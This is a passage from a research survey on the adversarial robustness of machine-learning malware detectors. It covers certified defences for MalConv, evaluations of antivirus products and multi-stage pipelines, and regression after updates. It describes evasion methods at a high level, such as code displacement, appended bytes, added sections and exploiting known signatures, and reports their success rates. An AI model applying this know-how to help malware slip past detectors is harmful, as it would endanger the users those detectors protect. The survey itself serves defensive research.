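Hiding part of a file at random can disrupt an attack even without a mathematical guarantee. When Lucas and colleagues hid a quarter of each file's executable bytes from MalConv, the success rate of displacement attacks fell from 86% to 65%, but ordinary detection fell by 40 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues remove far more of the file but combine the verdicts on many shortened copies:

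1. They make 1,000 copies of the file and delete each byte of each copy independently with a fixed probability, such as 99.5%.
2. A MalConv network classifies every copy, and the majority decides the verdict.
3. They make another 4,000 shortened copies, count how many agree with the verdict, and calculate a lower bound on the true rate of agreement at 95% confidence.
4. A formula turns that lower bound into a certified radius.

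The network is trained on shortened files because networks trained in the usual way generally do badly under this kind of voting. This weakness may also explain part of the masked MalConv's loss.

The proof compares what happens to the original file and to an altered one. Suppose an attacker substitutes r bytes. If a random copy happens to lose all r of them, it is identical to a copy of the original file, so the network must vote the same way. With deletion probability p, this happens with probability pʳ. The attacker might change the votes of all the other copies, which are a share 1 − pʳ of the total. If μ is the rate of agreement on the original file, the rate on the altered file is at least

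μ − (1 − pʳ)

The verdict holds as long as this is at least one half, which gives the certified radius

r = log(1.5 − μ) / log p, rounded down.

Huang and colleagues prove that substitutions are the worst case, so the same radius covers any mixture of substitutions, insertions and deletions.

At a deletion probability of 99.5%, no detector can certify a radius of more than 138 bytes, even if every copy of a file produces the same verdict. Beyond that point, more than half of the copies would contain at least one altered byte. The median radius in the test was 137 bytes, which requires a lower bound on agreement of about 99.7%, so nearly all the copies of a typical file produced the same verdict. A lower bound of 75% would reduce the radius to 57 bytes. Certifying more than 138 bytes requires more deletion, which leaves the network fewer bytes to classify.

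### What a larger radius costs

The next table shows results on about 13,900 test files, half of them malicious, at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Huang and colleagues also tested a version that deletes whole instructions, which they identified with a disassembler.

| Chance of deletion | Accuracy, deleting bytes | Median radius, bytes | Accuracy, deleting instructions | Median radius, instructions |
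|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary MalConv) | 98.9% | – | 98.9% | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 97.9% | 6 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 98.3% | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 97.6% | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 96.8% | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 86.1% | 689 |

A detector can work even when each copy of a file keeps only one byte in 200. Across 1,000 copies, more than 99% of the file's bytes appear at least once. Huang and colleagues also suggest that some clues survive deletion, such as the file's size and how often each byte value occurs.

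A radius measured in instructions is more useful than an equal radius measured in bytes, since one instruction can span several bytes. But it counts edits to the disassembler's output, so a change that misleads the disassembler could alter many instructions at once and fall outside the guarantee.

The accuracy figures make the cost look smaller than it is. At 99.5% deletion, accuracy fell by only 2.4 points, but the share of malware missed rose from 1.8% to 6.8%. The cost was higher on the 2020 collection that Lucas and colleagues used, where accuracy fell from 98.9% to 92.1% at 97% deletion and to 86.9% at 99%. (The paper's text puts the largest loss on this collection at 7 points, which fits only the first of these.)

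Huang and colleagues found a way to enlarge the radius for malware without missing more of it. They labeled a file malicious even if the network flagged only a small minority of its copies, and made the network stricter to keep false alarms at 0.5%. When just over 5% of the votes were enough, the median radius for malicious files rose from 137 to 578 bytes, and the detector missed 6.6% of malware. The radius for benign files fell to 10 bytes, which would make it easier for an attacker to cause false alarms.

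Each certificate also has up to a 5% chance of overstating the radius, because it is calculated from a sample of copies. Certifying the 27,832 test files in the 2020 collection took 500 hours with unoptimised software, or about a minute per file. The ordinary network classified them all in four minutes.

A fixed deletion rate may also be wasteful, since a long file can lose a larger share of its content than a short one and still be recognisable. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) vary the rate with the length of the input and prove guarantees for this method. They tested it on four language tasks but not on programs. On those tasks, it greatly increased the number of altered texts that a typical certificate covers.

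### Certified edits are much smaller than most attacks

A median guaranteed radius of 137 bytes was about 0.06% of file size. The smallest budget in Lucas and colleagues' attacks was 1%, about 18 times as much. Edits this small still matter for older defences such as signature rules. In a sample of files, Huang and colleagues found that 83% of the matches with one security company's rules were each triggered by fewer than 128 bytes.

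The researchers also directly attacked the version of the detector with 97% deletion, whose median radius was 22 bytes, using 500 malicious files from the first collection and 100 from the 2020 one. An attack counted as successful if any of five attempts evaded detection. The displacement and unused-space attacks had white-box access, and the figures for the other three are for black-box attacks.

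| Class of change | Median edit distance | Success on first collection, ordinary → certified detector | Success on 2020 collection, ordinary → certified detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6% → 0% | 1.0% → 0% |
| Obsolete part of the header | 58 bytes | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Code displacement | 17.2 KB | 73.8% → 56.7% | 94.1% → 74.5% |
| Bytes in unused space | 34.7 KB | 57.9% → 85.3% | 96.0% → 43.9% |
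| Added sections from benign files | 2.1 MB | 99.2% → 54.1% | 76.2% → 100% |

A radius of 137 bytes covers only two of the attacks, and those had almost no effect on the ordinary detector either. The displacement attack changed about 125 times that many bytes. Voting still reduced its success by 17 to 20 points, but the proof does not cover this improvement, and guided adversarial training gave much stronger protection. The two largest attacks succeeded more often against the certified detector than against the ordinary one on one collection, and less often on the other. Huang and colleagues suspect that changes this large can drown out the malicious content.

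### Voting over windows

If an attacker puts all the altered bytes in one place, a detector can limit the damage by classifying the file piece by piece. *DRSM* (2023) introduced a version of this idea for MalConv, with "only marginal accuracy drops" according to its abstract. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) extended the guarantee to inserted content. Its detector cuts each file into consecutive windows of 512 to 4,096 bytes, classifies each window separately and takes a majority vote. The guarantee is exact because the detector examines every window instead of a random sample.

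An overwritten block of p bytes can touch at most

Δ = p / z, rounded up, plus 1

windows of z bytes. Each window that changes sides takes one vote from "malicious" and gives one to "benign", so the verdict holds if "malicious" leads by at least 2Δ votes. For example, a 500,000-byte file has 977 windows of 512 bytes. Overwriting 5% of it in one block affects at most 50 windows, so the verdict is safe with a lead of 100 votes, or 539 of the 977. Inserting a block leaves the original votes in place and only adds new ones, so a lead of Δ is enough.

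Inserting content into a file would normally shift everything after it and change how the windows divide it. Gibert and colleagues prevent this by padding the header and each section to a whole number of windows. The guarantee therefore applies to blocks added at the end of the file or between sections. An insertion in the middle of a section would still shift the rest of that section.

The window-based MalConv model that was most accurate at small edit sizes used 512-byte windows. It correctly classified 96.1% of unaltered test files, compared with 97.0% for ordinary MalConv.

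| Size of the block, as a share of the file | Certified accuracy if it overwrites content | Certified accuracy if it is inserted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| 5% | 94.8% | 95.3% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 100% | – | 0% |

These limits are far larger than the 5% budget in the byte-appending attacks, so the guarantee fully covers those attacks. An attacker can still evade detection by adding as much content as the original file holds, which is easy if doubling the file size is acceptable. Small files are harder to protect. A 10,000-byte file has only three windows of 4,096 bytes, and changing two of them reverses the verdict.

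The guarantee is much weaker against scattered edits, because the formula counts at least two windows for every separate block. In the 977-window example, it covers at most 244 separate short edits, even if every window is classified as malicious. Those edits could total a few hundred bytes, which is similar to the radius from random deletion. Displacement alters the code at many points and adds bytes elsewhere, so a certificate for a single 5% block does not cover displacement with a 5% budget.

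Gibert and colleagues tested their detectors on 500 malicious files with an attack that combined several kinds of inserted content. Detection fell from 94.2% to 33.0% for ordinary MalConv and from 96.8% to 85.2% for the window-based version, with 81.6% guaranteed for the latter. It fell from 97.8% to 66.0% for a random-deletion version, but that comparison is unfair because Gibert and colleagues deleted only 3% of the bytes. They described this as the original setting, but Huang and colleagues deleted between 90% and 99.9%. By the radius formula, 3% deletion cannot certify even one edit.

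### A guarantee about feature vectors

The guarantees from random deletion and window voting concern files. *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, from April 2026, offers one about the list of numbers that a detector extracts from a file. Its main detector uses decision trees on 2,381 features, such as byte counts and details of a program's sections. The researchers make 50 copies of the list, set random groups of features to zero in each, add random noise to some of the others and take a majority vote. They then calculate a radius:

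R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the size of the noise, p is a lower bound on the majority's share of the votes, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. In the worked example, 90 of 100 copies vote "malicious", p is about 0.78 and σ is 0.3, so the radius is 0.23.

This radius is a straight-line distance between feature vectors, which is hard to relate to changes in a program. Many of the features are counts, and if the researchers left them unscaled, as is common with decision trees, raising a single count by one would move the vector by 1, more than four times the radius in the example.

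The proof is also doubtful. The formula applies when noise is added to every number in every copy, but here only about a tenth of them receive noise. In most copies, a feature changed by an attacker would therefore have no noise added to it. A detector that relied heavily on that feature could change its verdict after an edit well inside the stated radius.

The researchers also ran the test malware through a program that rewrites instructions without changing behaviour, as metamorphic viruses do. The ordinary detector caught 99.80% of the rewritten files and the smoothed one 99.86%, so smoothing had almost no room to help. Most rewritten files had feature vectors over 99% similar to the originals. A large gap appeared only after the researchers added synthetic noise to the vectors. At the highest noise level, the ordinary detector caught 84.14% and the smoothed one 99.60%. However, the smoothed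 detector had trained on the same sort of noise, and the noisy vectors did not have to come from working programs.

### Detectors robust by design

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) argue in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that limiting the size of a change makes little sense for malware, because the victim never looks at the bytes. Such a limit makes sense for images, where a large change is visible. For malware, they limit the kinds of change instead. Their guarantee covers any number of edits, as long as they all come from a list of transformations that the attacker is assumed to have.

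The method needs two conditions. First, no transformation on the list can lower a feature. For instance, an attacker might be able to add sections to a file but not remove them. Second, the detector must be monotonic, meaning that its score never falls when a feature rises. No series of listed transformations can then turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one. Although the detector works on features, the guarantee applies to programs because the list describes what an attacker can do to a file. The guarantee fails if an attacker finds a way to lower one of the features.

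Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features that they judged hard to lower without the malware's source code. Their monotonic models resisted every attack in the tests but were poor at telling malware from benign software. A monotonic neural network had an AUC of 69.0%, compared with 89.9% for an ordinary network on the same features. Monotonic boosted decision trees had an AUC of 76.2%, compared with 92.3% for ordinary ones. This is probably partly because no feature in a monotonic detector can count as evidence that a program is harmless.

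The team also proved that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic one applied to suitably processed features. Finding the right processing is difficult. Their second system, ERDALT, learns it from 1,033 examples of altered malware. For example, if an attacker swaps one system function for an equivalent, the first function's count falls and the second's rises, but their sum stays the same, so ERDALT can learn to use the sum.

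Gimenez and colleagues say that ERDALT is not certified, because it can account only for transformations that appear in its examples. It had an AUC of 93.0% and resisted the attacks on 96.0% of files. Adversarially trained decision trees resisted the attacks on about as many files, with an AUC of 97.6%. A simpler approach, which discarded every feature that the example attacks had lowered and trained an ordinary random forest on the rest, also did better than ERDALT, with an AUC of 95.2% and resistance to every attack. The robustness tests used 200 malicious files and eight attacks, each limited to 60 seconds per file, so an attacker with more time might get more files through.

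## Tests on antivirus products and multi-stage detection systems

Most of the attacks and defences so far concern a single model. An antivirus product usually runs several checks, starting with those that need the least computation. It compares a file with signatures, passes it to a learned model that examines the file's contents, and may then run or emulate the program to observe its behaviour. An altered file must pass all of these checks, which should make evasion harder. But a signature depends on exact content, so a change that barely affects a learned model's score can stop the signature from matching. Vendors keep their designs secret, so researchers either test products from the outside or build their own imitations.

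### Four commercial products in 2018

In *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018), Fleshman, Raff and colleagues compared four commercial antivirus products with two models they had trained on about two million files. One model was MalConv, and the other counted n-grams of bytes instead of opcodes. The licences barred the team from naming the products.

In the main test, the team made up to ten random changes to each of 1,000 malicious files, stopping if a file evaded the detector. The changes included renaming or adding sections, appending bytes and editing the header. Only one of the nine types of change involved instructions, and it added a new starting point that leads to the original one without altering the existing instructions. In a separate test, they packed about 80,000 malicious and benign files.

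| Detector | Malware detected | Benign files flagged | Files that evaded after random changes, of 1,000 | Malware detected after packing | Benign files flagged after packing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte n-grams | 98.7% | 7.9% | 3 | 95.0% | 25.2% |
| MalConv | 97.2% | 9.3% | 20 | 92.2% | 31.9% |
| Product 1 | 99.5% | 5.7% | 783 | 60.8% | 3.0% |
| Product 2 | 64.9% | 0.6% | – | 56.5% | 0.7% |
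| Product 3 | 80.5% | 1.5% | 130 | 57.6% | 0.9% |
| Product 4 | 91.9% | about 6% | 215 | 95.2% | 6.6% |

Product 1 detected nearly all the unaltered malware, then lost about four fifths of those detections to random changes. The vendors had probably collected many of the test files already, so the product may have recognised their exact contents. Product 4 detected more of the malware after it was packed, which suggests that the product unpacks files before judging them. The learned models caught most packed malware, but they also flagged a quarter to a third of packed benign programs. Most of the packed files in their training data were malicious, so they had partly learned to treat packing as a sign of malware.

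Fleshman and colleagues concluded that the learned models were more robust than the antivirus products. The results support this only for changes that were not guided by the models. Guided displacement later evaded MalConv on more than 90% of files. The models' low thresholds also made evasion difficult, and at its threshold MalConv flagged 9.3% of benign files.

The team also overwrote up to 2,048 bytes in a part of each malicious file that mattered to the n-gram model. This hardly affected either learned model, but all four products detected fewer of the files. The overwritten bytes could include instructions, and the team did not require the files to keep working, so some may no longer have been harmful.

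The test most directly concerned with instructions put malicious code into 13,560 benign programs, largely by reusing instructions the programs already contained. Unlike a behaviour-preserving change, this makes a harmless program harmful. MalConv flagged 17.6% of the programs before the change and 18.8% after it. Three antivirus products flagged about 1% of the altered programs. Product 4's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 32.9%, perhaps because its vendor had prepared for this technique.

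Fleshman and colleagues trained an n-gram model specifically to recognise programs altered in this way, and it was 97.6% accurate. The changes therefore left traces that a model could learn, but the original training data contained too few altered programs. The team suggested adding more through augmentation, but warned that this might improve detection of that alteration without helping against new ones.

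### Five scanning engines in 2023

In *Burning the Adversarial Bridges*, Abusnaina, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested four learned models and the engines of Avast, Arcabit, BitDefender, Malwarebytes and McAfee. They accessed the engines through VirusTotal and numbered them in random order, so readers cannot match a result to a vendor.

They altered 3,000 malicious files from 2020 by stripping information from the header, appending bytes from Windows system files, randomising the unused gaps between sections, or adding whole sections copied from Windows files. None of these changes edited the malware's existing instructions, although a copied section may contain instructions of its own. The table shows detection rates for three of the models at a 1% false-alarm rate.

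| Model | Unaltered | Header stripped | Bytes appended | Gaps randomised | Sections added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on file features | 54.5% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 52.9% | 30.7% |
| Image network | 52.2% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 52.3% | 31.6% |
| MalConv | 46.9% | 27.4% | 47.9% | 46.6% | 31.2% |

Each model was most vulnerable to changes to the features it relies on. The decision trees use header information directly, and appended bytes change the whole image that the image network classifies. The models missed about half of the unaltered malware, partly because Abusnaina and colleagues had removed near-duplicates from their collection.

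Appending bytes also cut the engines' detection by as much as 38%. Adding sections lowered every engine's detection rate, in one case from 73.2% to 14.3% and in another from 89.3% to 69.0%. But stripping the header made four of the five engines detect more malware.

Abusnaina and colleagues then cleaned each file before scanning it by deleting appended bytes, stripping the header and resetting the gaps. This cancelled the first three changes, and four engines detected more of the ordinary malware after cleaning. Cleaning could not remove added sections, which look like legitimate parts of the program. The team therefore built a detector that describes each section separately, so an added section does not alter the description of the others. At the 1% limit, it caught 51.7% of cleaned malware without added sections and 51.3% with them.

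That is a small sacrifice for robustness compared with the 54.5% of the best ordinary model, but the test is weak evidence about false alarms in use because all of the benign files came from Windows installations. A detector could do well by recognising Microsoft's software and might flag many programs from other developers.

### Limits of product tests

Researchers know the data, threshold and version of a detector they train themselves, but may know none of these for a commercial product. Withholding product names also prevents other researchers from checking a result. Vendors update their products continually, so the same test could give a different answer a month later.

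Fleshman and colleagues wanted to test each product on malware that appeared after its last update, to see how well it handles unfamiliar files. They could not get older versions of the products or afford the data on when each file first appeared, so their test probably overstates detection of new malware.

Other conditions may make products look worse than they are. VirusTotal engines scan files that nobody has opened. An installed product may also monitor a program after it starts or check with the vendor's servers, so it could stop a file that the engine missed. Fleshman and colleagues ran actual products but switched off cloud features that might upload their files. Both studies therefore measured how well products scan files, and evasion in either one does not mean the malware would have caused harm.

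None of the studies of products or multi-stage systems documents a real attacker using guided instruction changes. Fleshman and colleagues describe ordinary obfuscation, including malware that changes its form from copy to copy, as widespread and successful. This is evidence that attackers use unguided changes, but not of how often they optimise instructions against a particular model.

### What the extra stages contribute

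Combining detectors helps when they miss different files. *Statically Detecting Adversarial Malware through Randomised Chaining* (2021) reports that files altered to fool one antivirus detector seldom fool another. The researchers picked ten detectors at random from a larger collection and called a file malicious if any of the ten did, which caught 99.5% of altered files. This rule also increases false alarms. Ten independent detectors that each flag 1% of benign files would together flag almost 10%.

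A detection pipeline checks a file in stages and stops as soon as one stage raises an alarm, so most malware never reaches the stages that need the most computation. *SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) builds such a pipeline from about 2,700 public signatures, MalConv, a decision-tree model and a model that examines a program's behaviour in an emulator.

The team altered 1,000 malicious files to evade the decision-tree model by adding content from benign programs, without changing any instructions. Adding sections let 388 files evade the model, but the full pipeline still caught 86% of them, so about 54 of the original 1,000 evaded the whole pipeline. Appending bytes let 469 files evade the model, and the pipeline caught 87% of those.

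Signatures contributed more to detection than behaviour analysis, although behaviour analysis should be the stage least affected by such changes. When the attack added sections to the malware, the pipeline caught 76% of the evading files without the behaviour stage and 71% without the signatures. Some of the benign content that the attack copied into the malware matched signatures that the original files had not. Other signatures stopped working because they apply only to files below a certain size.

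The emulator also failed on 39% of the files in one collection and 45% in the other, and some programs behaved differently when it ran them again. Ponte, Trizna and colleagues treated files as benign if no stage could analyse them, because treating failures as malicious would have raised the pipeline's false-alarm rate from about 4% to 38% on one collection and from 6% to 26% on the other.

### The trade-off between speed and robustness

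The most detailed measurements come from *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers built a three-stage detector called OBELISK, modelled on what vendors disclose about their products. They note that public testing platforms report products' detection rates and false alarms but not their robustness or computing requirements.

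OBELISK first checks a program against 236 signatures and a list of known Windows files. The team discarded every signature that caused a false alarm on the training data. The second stage applies decision trees to features such as byte counts, header fields and imported functions. This approach is older than raw-byte detection, but Ponte and colleagues found in *EXE-Bench* that such features withstood both attacks and five years of change better than most deep networks. The third stage emulates the program and passes a record of its behaviour to a transformer.

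In the standard version, the second stage can only flag files as malicious, so every benign file outside the known list goes on to emulation. In the faster versions, the second stage can also clear files. Its decision trees estimate the probability p that a file is malware. The file is classified as benign if p ≤ δ and malicious if p ≥ 1 − δ, and only files in between go to emulation. The team tried 12 values of δ between 0.0001 and 0.037. Two of the faster versions also save training time by leaving out files that an earlier stage has already classified.

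| Version | Files used to train the decision trees | Behaviour reports used to train the last stage | Files cleared before emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100,212 | 67,611 | Known Windows files only |
| 1 | 100,212 | 67,611 | Also files with p ≤ δ |
| 2 | 79,319 | 67,611 | Also files with p ≤ δ |
| 3 | 79,319 | 3,373 to 59,461, depending on δ | Also files with p ≤ δ |

The test set held 17,495 malicious and 19,809 benign files. The standard version took at least four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as the faster versions. Training took at least 100 hours for every version except version 3, mostly because emulating a file took about 8.1 seconds. Version 3, with δ set to 0.037, was the quickest to train and still caught about 96% of malware at a false-alarm rate of roughly 1%.

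The savings made the system easier to evade. The team altered 700 malicious files by adding content or appending bytes, again without changing instructions, and counted an attack as successful if any altered copy of a file evaded the system. The standard version was the most robust under almost every assumption about the attacker, and version 3 was the least robust. Even at its most robust setting, with δ at about 0.003, version 3 detected up to ten percentage points less altered malware on average than the standard version.

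A large δ lets an attacker avoid the behaviour stage, because the pipeline labels a file benign without further examination if its estimated probability of malware falls below 0.037. In version 3 at this setting, the behaviour stage was trained on only 3,373 reports and stopped almost none of the altered files that reached it.

Keeping the signatures secret mattered as much as the system's design. Signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks on the standard version when the attacker did not know them, but only about 25% when the attacker did. Products often store their signatures on customers' computers, where an attacker can study them. Attacks also slowed the system, because altered files were larger and more of them reached the emulation stage.

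The systems are probably less robust than these measurements suggest. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues aimed their attacks at the first two stages and then tested the resulting files on the whole system, because each query to the whole system would have meant waiting for the emulator. They also excluded files that the emulator could not process. Neither OBELISK nor SLIFER was tested against displaced or rewritten code, so there are no results for a complete pipeline comparable to the 2023 results for guided instruction changes against MalConv.

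### Updates that lose old detections

Regression occurs when an updated detector misses files that the old version caught. Overall detection rates can hide it. Suppose an old detector catches 9,500 of 10,000 malicious files and its replacement catches 9,600. If the new one misses 3% of the files that the old one caught, 285 known threats now get through, even though the detection rate has risen by one percentage point. Customers may notice the 285 misses more than the 385 new detections.

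*Regression aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* studies detectors that learn from new malware in successive updates. Across three collections of Android apps, up to 3–6% of previously detected malware went undetected after an update. The paper proposes a training penalty to discourage such losses.

Adversarial training can cause regression too. The network that Lucas and colleagues trained on all three attacks missed about 675 more malicious test files than the original MalConv, so it must have lost at least 5% of the original's detections. According to *Robustness Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, an update meant to make a model more robust can also make some inputs vulnerable to attacks that previously failed on them.

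EXE-scanner is a plugin designed to avoid this trade-off. Developers chain it to an existing Windows detector as a second model, without retraining the detector. The plugin is trained on adversarial examples rather than ordinary malware. If an alarm from either model counts, every file that the first model flagged stays flagged. But developers must then either accept more false alarms or raise a threshold, which could bring back some regression.

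A second model of this kind also depends on the altered files having something in common. The separate classifier in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* recognised files with displaced code almost perfectly but did much worse on files whose code was rewritten in place.
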